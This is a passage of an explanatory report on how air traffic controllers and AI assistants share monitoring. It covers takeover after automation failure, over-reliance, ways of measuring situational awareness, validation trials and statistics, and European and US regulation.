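Karlsruhe provides some evidence for independent monitoring, because its own system detected the conflict while Zurich's visual alert was missing. But the same technical work had disabled both that alert and Zurich's telephone lines, so Karlsruhe's controllers could not warn Zurich despite trying to call eleven times. An assessor should therefore check whether one fault or maintenance job can disable both an aid and its backup.

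### Out of the loop

A controller who mainly supervises can lose situational awareness even when the AI makes no mistakes. BFU notes that a controller working alone at night is normally at more risk of losing awareness from too little work than from too much. Signs of this loss may include long periods without giving an instruction, little scanning, and slow or repeated corrections after taking over from the AI.

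Not all automation has this effect. Besides the research that favoured automating information gathering and action over analysis, Radišić and colleagues cite studies in which even intermediate levels of automation helped people maintain awareness. This makes sense, because a controller who doesn't have to search for an aircraft's flight level has more time to think about what it means.

Radišić and colleagues conclude that automation will help most if it takes over monitoring and leaves the higher-level decisions to people. That seems to go further than the finding, because monitoring involves analysis, such as comparing flights and predicting conflicts, as well as gathering information. The research supports an AI that shows the exit level and the current rate of climb side by side. It gives less support to one that works out which aircraft will miss their exit levels and shows only the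 answer.

Another countermeasure is to vary how much the automation does. Radišić and colleagues report, without giving figures, that the MINIMA project found this can reduce the out-of-the-loop effect. In an en-route sector, the AI might return transfers and routine level changes to the controller after a quiet half hour, then take them back as traffic builds. The timing would be difficult, because if the AI returned the tasks just before a busy period, the controller would have extra work while her picture of the traffic was still incomplete.

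Radišić and colleagues expect some out-of-the-loop effect at high levels of automation, whatever countermeasures are used. If they are right, a provider has to plan for a controller who takes over without full situational awareness.

### Taking over in the Delft experiment

*Situation Awareness Prompts* tested whether regular questions about the traffic could prepare people to take over control. Eight staff members and students at Delft University of Technology supervised a fully automated sector. None was a professional controller, but all had taken part in similar studies. A script controlled about 12 aircraft at a time, all at flight level 290, and the simulation ran at twice normal speed.

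About every 100 seconds, a yes-or-no question appeared in a box next to the radar display, and the participant had 30 seconds to answer it. In some runs, the questions were about perception and comprehension (for example, whether a particular aircraft was a heavy type). In others, they were about comprehension and projection (for example, whether one aircraft had to overtake another to avoid a conflict with a third).

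An alarm signalled that the automation had failed after either 7 or 29 minutes of supervision. The questions then stopped, and the participant had to control the traffic by changing headings and speeds, with four conflicts still to come. Each participant experienced an early and a late failure with each kind of question.

*Situation Awareness Prompts* reports these results:

- **Workload:** Ratings jumped after the failure, but the jump was smaller when participants had answered projection questions, especially after 29 minutes of supervision. The effect was statistically significant. (The paper gives χ²(3) = 12.57 and p = 0.016, but that statistic corresponds to a p-value of about 0.006, so the paper may have misprinted a figure or applied a correction.)
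- **Safety:** No aircraft lost separation in any condition. The short-term conflict alert seemed to be active for less of the time after projection questions, but the difference was not significant.
- **Control efficiency:** The kind of question made no significant difference to the number of heading or speed instructions. After the late failure, participants varied more in how many heading instructions they gave, perhaps because some had stopped paying attention.

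The experiment found no safety benefit, but that result is not conclusive. Eight people are too few to reveal a modest effect, and there were no losses of separation for the questions to prevent. The workload result has a larger problem, because every participant answered questions in every run. The experiment therefore compares two kinds of question and can't show that either is better than asking none.

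The experiment also tested an easy kind of failure, because participants knew that one would happen and an alarm told them when it did. They did not have to notice that the automation was wrong, work out which functions still worked, or deal with different altitudes and radio calls.

The researchers doubt that the questions would suit live operations, because answering them distracts controllers and gives them no practice in controlling. They suggest using the questions in training instead. Participants who first experienced an early failure found the questions more useful, but also more annoying.

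### A sector above its normal limit

A takeover is harder if the sector has more traffic than one controller could handle alone. *Human machine collaboration in en route operations* explains that control centres limit the traffic in each sector so that controllers can maintain awareness and make decisions in time. If a provider raised a sector's limit from 12 aircraft to 15 because an AI shares the work, the 25 percent increase would match the best result DLR has reported for its digital controller.

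The figures in this example are assumed for illustration. The AI fails while the controller is handling six aircraft and the AI is handling nine. Each flight takes 12 minutes to cross the sector, so one aircraft enters and another leaves every 48 seconds.

To rebuild her picture of the traffic, the controller needs about 10 seconds to read the label, route and cleared level of each of the AI's nine flights, or 90 seconds in all. But she must also answer first calls and transfer departing flights, which take 10 seconds each and fill 25 seconds of every minute. With 35 seconds a minute left for checking, she needs more than two and a half minutes to get through all nine flights, even if nothing goes wrong. The short-term conflict alert gives only two minutes' warning, so a conflict could become urgent before she has looked at both aircraft.

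She therefore can't work through the nine flights in the order they appear on the screen. A sensible order would be:

| Order | What she must establish | What could help her |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Which functions have stopped, and whether the short-term conflict alert still works | A status message that names each lost function |
| 2 | Which pairs could get too close in the next three minutes | The conflict alert, and the AI's last list of conflicts with the time it was made |
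| 3 | Which aircraft are climbing or descending, to what level, and whether their pilots have read back the AI's last instructions | A log of the AI's instructions that survives the failure |
| 4 | Which aircraft are about to enter or leave, and on what terms | The planning controller |
| 5 | Which cruising aircraft will cross later at the same level | The radar display and flight strips |

The controller acts as soon as she finds a pair of aircraft that needs urgent attention, even if her picture of the traffic is incomplete. Changing an aircraft's level is often a good first step, because 1,000 feet of vertical separation is easy to confirm and does not depend on the wind. She can leave direct routes and other improvements until later.

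The AI's last list of conflicts is still useful if the software crashed a few seconds ago. If the AI failed because it was using wrong data, the list may be wrong too, and hiding it would be safer. The status message should therefore distinguish a crash from unreliable data where possible.

Meanwhile, the planning controller has to reduce the traffic by asking neighbouring sectors to hold flights, send them around the sector or keep them at levels that belong to another sector. These measures take time because aircraft close to the boundary are already committed. Suppose the restrictions take five minutes to have any effect and then halve the rate at which flights enter. The sector stays at 15 aircraft for five minutes, then loses about one every 96 seconds, and gets back to 12 after nearly ten minutes. Even if the neighbours could stop all entries after five minutes, getting back to 12 would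 take about seven and a half minutes.

The sector is therefore furthest above its limit when the controller's picture is weakest. A fallback procedure can make this worse by increasing the required separation. If it rises from 5 to 7 miles, as it did in Zurich, roughly 40 percent more crossing pairs at the same level will count as conflicts.

Delaying departures reduces traffic later but does not help in the first ten minutes, because flights still on the ground do not affect the sector that soon. Splitting the sector between two controllers could help sooner if a second controller is close enough and a workstation is ready. In Zurich, the resting controller was beyond calling distance. The second controller would also need a briefing from the first, who would have the least time to give one.

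A provider could avoid much of the problem by keeping the limit at 12 aircraft until it has shown that a controller can recover from a failure with 15. The Delft participants handled about 12 in a much simpler task, so their success is no evidence that a controller could recover with 15. A compromise would be to allow 15 only when a second controller is at the next desk and the neighbouring sectors have room to take some of the flights.

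### Declining manual skill

The controller also needs the skill to do what the AI was doing. If a sector has four conflicts an hour and the AI resolves nine out of ten, she needs ten hours to get the practice she used to get in one. The AI probably leaves her the difficult cases, so she may lose the routine ones that helped her build speed.

According to allAfrica, Hendrikse's survey links this to over-reliance. When automation fails, workload rises sharply, and controllers who have relied on it may no longer have the experience to control traffic procedurally, using position reports and estimated times to keep aircraft apart. This is plausible, but showing how fast their skills decline would require testing the same controllers over time.

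Ordinary proficiency checks might not reveal the decline. At the time of the Überlingen accident, Zurich's controllers usually had two refresher days a year and an annual multiple-choice test, with no time limit and every manual available. They had no practical checks. A controller who knows the fallback procedure could pass such a test even if she couldn't use the procedure with 15 aircraft on the screen.

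Regular simulator sessions without the AI would be a better check and would also give controllers practice. Radišić and colleagues report that the European project AUTOPACE proposed training controllers to handle system failures and recover control. Providers could also have controllers work quiet periods without the AI, although this would not prepare them for a failure in heavy traffic. It is not yet known how much practice is enough.

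### The work of checking the AI

Most of these countermeasures add to the work that the AI's requests and proposals already create. *Situation Awareness Prompts* lists five basic control tasks and argues that automation adds a sixth, monitoring the automation, as long as the controller remains responsible. Radišić and colleagues also cite findings that this monitoring takes considerable effort.

The sign of failure is that total workload stays the same or rises while the controller gives fewer instructions. She may also begin to work around the system. Most respondents in Hendrikse's survey said their automated systems were mostly not interoperable and that they used temporary, non-standard procedures to get around the limitations. According to Hendrikse, this led to incidents, including reduced separation.

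Checking an AI system takes more work when its behaviour is inconsistent. SafeTeam, a research project on safe automation in aviation, warns that some AI systems give different outputs for inputs that appear identical. A controller can learn to check slow turboprops herself if the AI always misses conflicts with them, but if its misses follow no pattern she can recognise, she has to check everything or accept the risk.

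Radišić and colleagues recommend automation that monitors itself and degrades gracefully, giving up functions one at a time while the rest keep running. If the conflict module encountered unfamiliar traffic, for instance, the AI could withdraw its conflict predictions but continue to check cleared levels. The controller would then have to take over only one task. However, self-monitoring can also fail. Radišić and colleagues present their recommendation as a design principle and do not test its effect on workload.

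### Listing the hazards in advance

A risk assessment should identify such failures before controllers use the system. According to CORDIS, AISA's team and advisory board held a risk assessment workshop on 8 March 2022, and the project proposed measures to keep the system safe. The summary doesn't specify the hazards or the measures, and the assessment isn't in CORDIS's list of the project's public reports, so another provider can't build on it from these records.

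AISA's published results suggest some entries for such a list, including missed and false conflicts, wrongly accepted flights and slower processing in heavy traffic. Slow processing could be easy to overlook because the messages are still correct, only too late. A time limit on each result would make the delay visible. For example, the display could mark the latest check as out of date once it is more than 10 seconds old.

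An assessor also has to decide how much protection the controller provides. SafeTeam notes that current risk assessments treat a human as the main safety barrier, but automation may reduce that person to passive oversight. An assessment that gives the controller full credit for catching the AI's errors is too optimistic if she has stopped checking, relies on the same wrong data as the AI, or has more aircraft than she can handle alone.

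## Testing the team and approving it for use

A provider can measure how well a controller catches an AI's errors before relying on her to catch them. The provider needs to find out what she and the AI each get right about the traffic, whether she notices when the AI is wrong, and how often both miss the same problem. Regulators then have to decide whether the evidence is good enough to approve the team for use.

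### Measuring what a controller knows

The most direct way to measure a controller's situational awareness is to ask her. In the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), researchers stop the simulation at a random moment, blank the displays and ask questions such as "Which aircraft are climbing?" They then compare her answers with the simulator's record. This gives an objective score, but *A Review of Situation Awareness Assessment Approaches in Aviation Environments* (Nguyen, Lim and colleagues, 2018) warns that the freeze disrupts the task and that the score may reflect memory instead of awareness. A controller who can read a flight level from a label in half a second has little reason to memorise it, so she may lose points for sensibly relying on the display.

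In the Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM), the researcher asks the controller a question while the traffic keeps moving and the displays stay on, and records whether she answers correctly and how long she takes. If she knows where to look, she will answer quickly. The drawback is that a question can make her notice a conflict she had missed, which may have affected AISA's second experiment.

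EUROCONTROL adapted SPAM for controllers as SASHA_L, in which an expert prepares questions to suit the traffic. This keeps the questions relevant, but preparing them is demanding, and two controllers may get questions of different difficulty. After a run, controllers also answer questions about their own awareness in a companion questionnaire, SASHA_Q.

Self-ratings like these don't interrupt the work, but people can't report what they never noticed. They also tend to rate their awareness highly when the run went well. Expert observers can rate a controller without disturbing her much, though they see only her behaviour, and she may behave differently because they are watching.

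Researchers can also infer awareness from performance, for example by counting late instructions. Nguyen and colleagues point out that an experienced person may perform well with poor awareness, while a novice may understand the situation and still handle it badly. AISA's first experiment relied on this kind of inference.

A reasonable compromise is to ask questions in some runs and not in others with the same traffic. If controllers find more conflicts in the runs with questions, the questions are probably helping them.

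None of these methods has a pass mark. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) cites an analysis that found 47 studies in which situational awareness predicted performance. That is a good reason to measure it, but providers can't derive a safe score from this finding.

### Asking the controller and the AI the same question

According to Baumgartner's *How to participate actively in ATM Research in Europe*, AWARE plans to compare the controller's awareness with the AI's. One way to do this is to put the same question to both, such as "If nobody gives any more instructions, will these two aircraft lose separation in the next five minutes?" The controller answers yes or no, and a program runs the equivalent query on the AI's database for the same moment.

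The researchers also need to know the right answer, which they can get by copying the simulation at that moment and running the copy forward for five minutes without new instructions. The question needs to specify that no new instructions are given. Otherwise, a controller who was about to turn one aircraft could correctly answer no while the AI correctly answered yes.

Suppose 100 such questions give these results:

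| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Controller right** | 80 | 8 |
| **Controller wrong** | 7 | 5 |

On 100 questions, the controller is right 88 times and the AI 87 times. They agree 85 times, including 5 when both are wrong. Suppose that after a few months she accepts the AI's answer every time. Agreement rises to 100, but she is right only 87 times, and both are wrong on 13 questions instead of 5. A project that measured success by agreement would report this as a large improvement.

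Agreement can also be high because the questions are easy, since most pairs of aircraft never come close to each other. About half of the questions should therefore be about real conflicts.

Researchers can still use disagreements to decide what to investigate. Designers can accept more disagreement on some items than on others. Cleared levels should match every time, while two estimates of the time to a conflict could differ by 20 seconds without much harm.

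Researchers can also question the controller and the AI about each other. They could ask the controller which aircraft the AI is not checking and compare her answer with the AI's log. They could then compare the AI's estimate of whether she has noticed a particular aircraft with her own answer. This second comparison would provide the error rates needed for a detector of lapses.

### A test in five stages

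Reviewing the design on paper can identify some of the situations worth testing. *A Human Centric Design Approach for Future Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* (Kirwan, Venditti and colleagues, 2024) describes such a review from the European HAIKU project. A human-factors specialist, the designer, an AI developer and an operational user work through 160 questions about the design. They also draw a timeline of what the person and the AI each do, and use it to ask what could go wrong.

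Kirwan and colleagues used this method on a tool that advises tower controllers on the order in which aircraft should use a runway. In one scenario, the connection to the display failed, so the controller did not see changes in the order. In another, the tool left out flying-school aircraft that appeared unannounced. In a third, a new controller took over while the order was changing. An en-route team could test versions of all three. Each analysis typically took one to five days, which is little effort compared with simulator time.

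The simulations could then follow this sequence:

| Stage | What happens | What to measure | Failure it could reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Baseline | Controllers work without the AI | Missed conflicts, time to act, answers to questions, workload | Problems that already exist |
| 2. AI working | The AI gives correct information | The same, plus unnecessary messages and time spent on the AI's requests | Distraction, or extra work that cancels the benefit |
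| 3. AI wrong | It misses a conflict, reports a false one or uses a wrong cleared level | Share of errors the controller catches, and needless instructions to pilots | Over-reliance |
| 4. AI silent | It stops checking without notice | Time until somebody notices, and problems missed before then | A silent failure that looks like a quiet sector |
| 5. Recovery | The controllers learn that the AI has failed and continue without it | Time to find urgent pairs, conflict alerts, and time until answers return to the baseline | Lost awareness or skill, or too much traffic |

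The baseline should use the sector's current staffing and tools. If two people normally work the sector, comparing the AI with one person would make the AI look better than it is. The traffic should be equally difficult in each stage, but with different callsigns and directions so that controllers don't recognise it. If the provider plans to raise the traffic limit, it should also run the last four stages at the new limit.

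Controllers also need time to get used to a working AI before it fails. In a half-day trial, they may check everything carefully because the system is new and they know researchers are watching. As in normal work, they should know that faults can occur, but not when. Repeating the baseline after several months could show whether their skills have declined. The SafeTeam Consortium's *Human factors design principles for an en-route digital assistant* (2023) also recommends that validation consider loss of skill. It describes another hard case, in which part of the system fails and an emergency on board an aircraft adds to the workload.

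A fairly small trial can reveal severe over-reliance. Suppose controllers find 80 percent of a given type of conflict in the baseline but only 40 percent when the AI has missed it. With the usual statistical settings (5 percent significance and 80 percent power), about 23 separate cases per condition would be enough to detect the drop. Detecting a drop from 80 to 70 percent would take about 290 per condition.

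### How many conflicts are enough

Rare joint misses need far more data. Suppose a provider wants 95 percent confidence that the controller and the AI both miss no more than one conflict in 1,000. If the true rate were exactly one in 1,000, the chance of seeing no joint miss in *n* conflicts would be 0.999ⁿ. This has to be 5 percent or less:

*n* ≥ ln(0.05) ÷ ln(0.999) ≈ 2,995

The provider therefore needs about 3,000 conflicts with no joint misses. One miss would raise the requirement to about 4,700. Even a good system could fail by chance: with a true joint-miss rate of one in 10,000, it would have about a one in four chance of at least one miss in 3,000 conflicts.

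Published trials are much smaller. AISA's analysis covered 78 conflicts, and the Hungarian trial of attention cues included 19 cues for conflicts. Even if the controllers and AISA's software had never missed the same conflict, 78 conflicts would show only that both miss fewer than about 3.8 percent, or one in 26.

At AISA's rate of about 14 conflicts an hour, 3,000 conflicts would take about 210 hours of simulation, which is expensive but possible. However, this calculation assumes that every conflict is an independent test. If 20 controllers each handled 150, one person's habits could affect many results, so the evidence would be weaker than that from 3,000 independent tests. It would also apply only to the software version and kinds of traffic tested.

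Missing one conflict in 1,000 may not be good enough either. Ten sectors with four conflicts an hour each would have 1,000 conflicts in 25 hours, so about one a day would get past both the controller and the AI.

### Replay and silent operation

A provider can collect much more data on the software alone by replaying recorded traffic. It can test the AI on thousands of hours of flights, including traffic recorded in storms and on unusual routes, and quickly check whether an update has made the AI worse. But controllers have already resolved most of the conflicts in the recordings. If the AI predicts a conflict and the controller in the recording then turned one of the aircraft, the recording doesn't show whether the prediction was right. Researchers have to simulate what would have happened without the turn.

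Replay could also reduce the number of conflicts the provider needs. The provider could collect recorded cases in which controllers acted too late and check whether the AI would have warned them in time. If controllers miss one conflict in ten, the AI can miss up to one in 100 of those cases before the joint rate exceeds one in 1,000. About 300 such cases without a miss by the AI would support a miss rate that low. This assumes that controllers will still miss only one in ten once they have the AI, which can't be checked from recordings.

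In silent operation, often called shadow mode, the AI receives live data but controllers don't see its output. This exposes the AI to real radar errors, late entries and changing winds. It also shows how many messages the AI would have sent about things controllers were already handling. But it can't show whether the AI's messages would distract controllers or whether they would stop checking, so it can't replace the simulations.

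The en-route assistant in the SafeTeam project ran in a shadow environment. The SafeTeam Consortium's *Digital Assistant Implementation and Regulatory Considerations* (2025) found that the assistant had no means of detecting drift, the gradual loss of accuracy as traffic changes. The assistant also didn't seem to show how uncertain its forecasts were. A long shadow period gives little protection against drift unless somebody keeps comparing the forecasts with what happened, and the comparison has to continue after controllers start using the tool.

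The SafeTeam Consortium lists the number of controller interventions, the time taken to resolve conflicts, and sector overload as measures for monitoring the system in service. The number of interventions is ambiguous by itself, since controllers may intervene less because the AI is preventing problems or because they have stopped noticing them.

### What European rules require

An EU provider that changes its air traffic control system has to assess the safety of the change, whether or not it involves AI. Regulation (EU) 2017/373 requires the assessment to cover equipment, procedures and people, the interactions between them, and planned ways of working when part of the system is unavailable. The provider identifies hazards, sets safety criteria, analyses the risks and specifies what it will monitor afterwards. It must also notify the competent authority, usually the national regulator,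 and wait for approval if the authority decides to review the change.

The SafeTeam Consortium concludes that a provider would validate an en-route assistant under its own safety management system. It found no dedicated certification route for tools that only forecast traffic complexity and advise on it. It also found that responsibility is not clearly divided among the software developer, the provider and the controller if the assistant's advice contributes to an incident. For now, the controller who makes the decision is liable.

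Rules from 2023 also require EASA to certify equipment that supports air traffic control in separating aircraft, so an AI that finds conflicts for the executive controller would probably need certification. EASA's *Information Session on NPA2025-06* (2025) presented proposed changes to the guidance for these rules, which would not alter the rules themselves.

EASA also classifies AI by its relationship with the person who uses it. The levels in the table are those EASA (2026) described to Asia-Pacific aviation authorities in September, and the subdivisions come from Kirwan and colleagues' reading of earlier EASA guidance. The examples are only illustrations.

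| Level | Relationship | Subdivisions | Possible example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The AI processes information with no direct user and no link to decisions | None | Sorting recorded flights for later study |
| 1 | The AI assists a person | 1A: machine-learning support; 1B: cognitive assistant | AISA's warning that an aircraft will miss its exit level |
| 2 | The AI decides or acts under human oversight | 2A: does tasks on request; 2B: takes the initiative and negotiates | DEMA repeating a route check (2A); DIRC controlling its own flights (2B) |
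| 3 | The AI operates with little or no human intervention | 3A: a person can intervene; 3B: nobody can | A program that runs a whole sector |

An assistant can move between levels during a shift. CODA's first two modes inform or recommend (roughly Level 1), while its most active mode starts tasks itself (closer to Level 2). A provider would presumably need evidence for the highest level the assistant can reach.

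EASA's specific rules for AI are still proposals. On 10 November 2025 it published Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, which sets out general specifications for trustworthy AI. These cover AI assurance, human factors and ethics for Levels 1 and 2, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*. A second proposal, then planned for 2026, would apply them to each area of aviation. EASA plans to amend rules on air traffic services, ground equipment and controller licensing, among others, so the changes could also affect controllers' training. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reported in September that the agency was still moving towards these domain-specific requirements.

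On 3 June 2026 EASA also published a draft third issue of its AI concept paper, which is guidance and not law, and invited comments until 12 August (EASA, 2026). The draft adds Level 3, reinforcement learning (in which software learns by trial and error) and symbolic AI, which works with explicit facts and rules. The addition of symbolic AI matters for systems like AISA, because evidence about AISA's learned conflict module would be of little use in assessing the rules in its knowledge graph.

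The EU AI Act, in force since 1 August 2024, affects air traffic control mainly through these aviation rules. Article 108 amends the EU's basic aviation regulation so that future aviation rules on AI safety components must take account of the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Those requirements include risk management, data quality, record-keeping, human oversight and accuracy. EASA presents its 2025 proposal as a response to these requirements.

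A log of suspected lapses could come under the Act more directly, because the Act separately classes as high-risk some AI that employers use to monitor and evaluate workers' performance and behaviour. A provider that used the log to judge controllers would therefore need legal advice on more than the aviation rules.

EASA suggests that regulators ask whether the evidence covers abnormal conditions and whether the expected human role is realistic in them, and these questions fit the five-stage test well. It also warns that simply placing a human "in the loop" is not enough. EASA thinks AI tools used by approved organisations may not need formal qualification if somebody fully and independently verifies their output. A provider might want to make a similar argument about a controller who checks an AI's proposals, but only the third stage could show whether she really checks them.

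### The American position

The FAA regulates aviation and runs air traffic control in the United States. Its 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* is mainly about aircraft, so it sets no test for a controller's AI. But one of its principles is to "treat AI as an algorithm or computer, not as a human". The FAA argues that human-like language makes it unclear who is responsible and leads people to expect software to fail as a person would.

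This objection to calling an AI a teammate is fair, but it doesn't rule out shared monitoring. EASA uses the term "human-AI teaming" and also wants regulators to ask who remains responsible. In practice, calling the AI a teammate may matter mostly for how providers train controllers to think about the system.

The FAA also distinguishes "learned" AI, whose designers fix its behaviour before use, from "learning" AI, which continues to adapt in operation. A learning AI may have changed a month after testing, so 3,000 conflicts without a joint miss would be evidence only about the version tested.

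Two other documents cover the FAA's own systems. *Human Factors Guidance for the Integration of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (Smith, Roth and colleagues, 2025) gives guidance on decision-support tools for air traffic control, including tools that generate alerts or recommend solutions to conflicts. The U.S. Department of Transportation's internal AI policy (2026) requires human oversight in every phase of a system's life and delegates approval of the FAA's uses of AI in line with the agency's independent powers. The policy is dated 26 August, but its effective date still reads "July XX, 2026".

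Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy has also ruled out replacing controllers with AI, according to CBS News' *Transportation Secretary Duffy on concerns of AI replacing air traffic controllers*. He could still allow an AI to do some of their monitoring, and how much is an open question. SMART offers little precedent because the FAA does not use it to separate aircraft. Bedford told lawmakers that the agency had embedded a safety officer in the SMART work, MeriTalk reported. A safety officer can help run a test, but the agency still needs to decide in advance what result would count as failure.

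### Why established risk methods fit poorly

Providers often present risks in a bow-tie diagram. The middle shows the event they want to avoid, such as two aircraft losing separation. The left side shows threats and the barriers against them, and the right side shows consequences and the measures that limit them. If the threat is a pilot climbing past the cleared level, the barriers might be the readback, the controller's monitoring and the AI's check. The short-term conflict alert would be on the right.

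At a two-day workshop at the UK Civil Aviation Authority in September 2024, 21 members of the SafeTeam project tested whether bow-tie analysis suits AI. They concluded that it doesn't suit higher levels of automation, according to the SafeTeam Consortium's *Bow-Tie Analysis and Alternative Risk Assessment Frameworks* (2025). Bow-ties work well for linear chains of cause and effect, but are less good at showing uncertain behaviour or effects that arise from the interaction between people and software.

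Over-reliance is an example, because the diagram shows the controller and the AI as separate barriers, but how carefully she checks can depend on how accurate the AI is.

The workshop's conclusion may be a little too strong. Bow-ties can include "escalation factors", which are reasons a barrier might fail, and over-reliance could be one of them. Some of the project's concerns also don't apply to every AI, because a learned model with fixed settings can give the same output each time it gets the same input. The workshop was a discussion and did not test several methods on the same finished system. The UK regulator has not formally endorsed the recommendations.

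The SafeTeam Consortium describes several alternatives, which do different jobs:

- **System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA)** looks for unsafe control actions. For an AI's warning, an analyst would ask what happens if it is missing, unnecessary, late or cut off too soon.
- **The Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM)** examines how small, normal variations combine. A controller may enter a clearance ten seconds late just as the AI is processing slowly, and together the delays may produce a false warning.
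- **A Bayesian network** links conditions by probability, so it can show that a wrong cleared level makes both the controller and the AI more likely to miss a problem.
- **Goal Structuring Notation (GSN)** sets out a safety argument and the evidence for each claim. It makes gaps easier to see, but the provider still has to find the hazards by other means.

The project's assistants were not mature enough to show which method works best. A provider could reasonably keep using bow-tie analysis for ordinary hazards, use STPA to find failures between the controller and the AI, and set out the resulting argument in GSN. None of these methods supplies missing data, and a Bayesian network will produce a precise-looking result even if the rate at which the controller and the AI both miss a problem is a guess.

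### The controllers' federation

IFATCA supports research on AI assistance but wants controllers to stay active. Marc Baumgartner, who coordinates its work with EASA and SESAR, says AWARE aims to support controllers in their tasks rather than replace them with automation. He is describing one project that IFATCA helped to shape, so his description doesn't show what the federation would think of a system like DIRC, which controls aircraft itself.

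IFATCA also wants to take part in the research from the start. Baumgartner writes that its experts had been frustrated because earlier projects asked for their comments only after others had designed the work. In 2021 the federation led an unsuccessful bid for a project called COLLEAGUE. It later joined CODA and AWARE, and in AWARE it leads the working group that develops the test scenarios.

That should make the scenarios more realistic, since controllers know which informal practices and awkward situations a designer is likely to miss. But a project partner also has an interest in the project's success, so for a test that will support approval, it would be safer if somebody outside the project chose some of the failures and kept them secret from the developers and the participating controllers.
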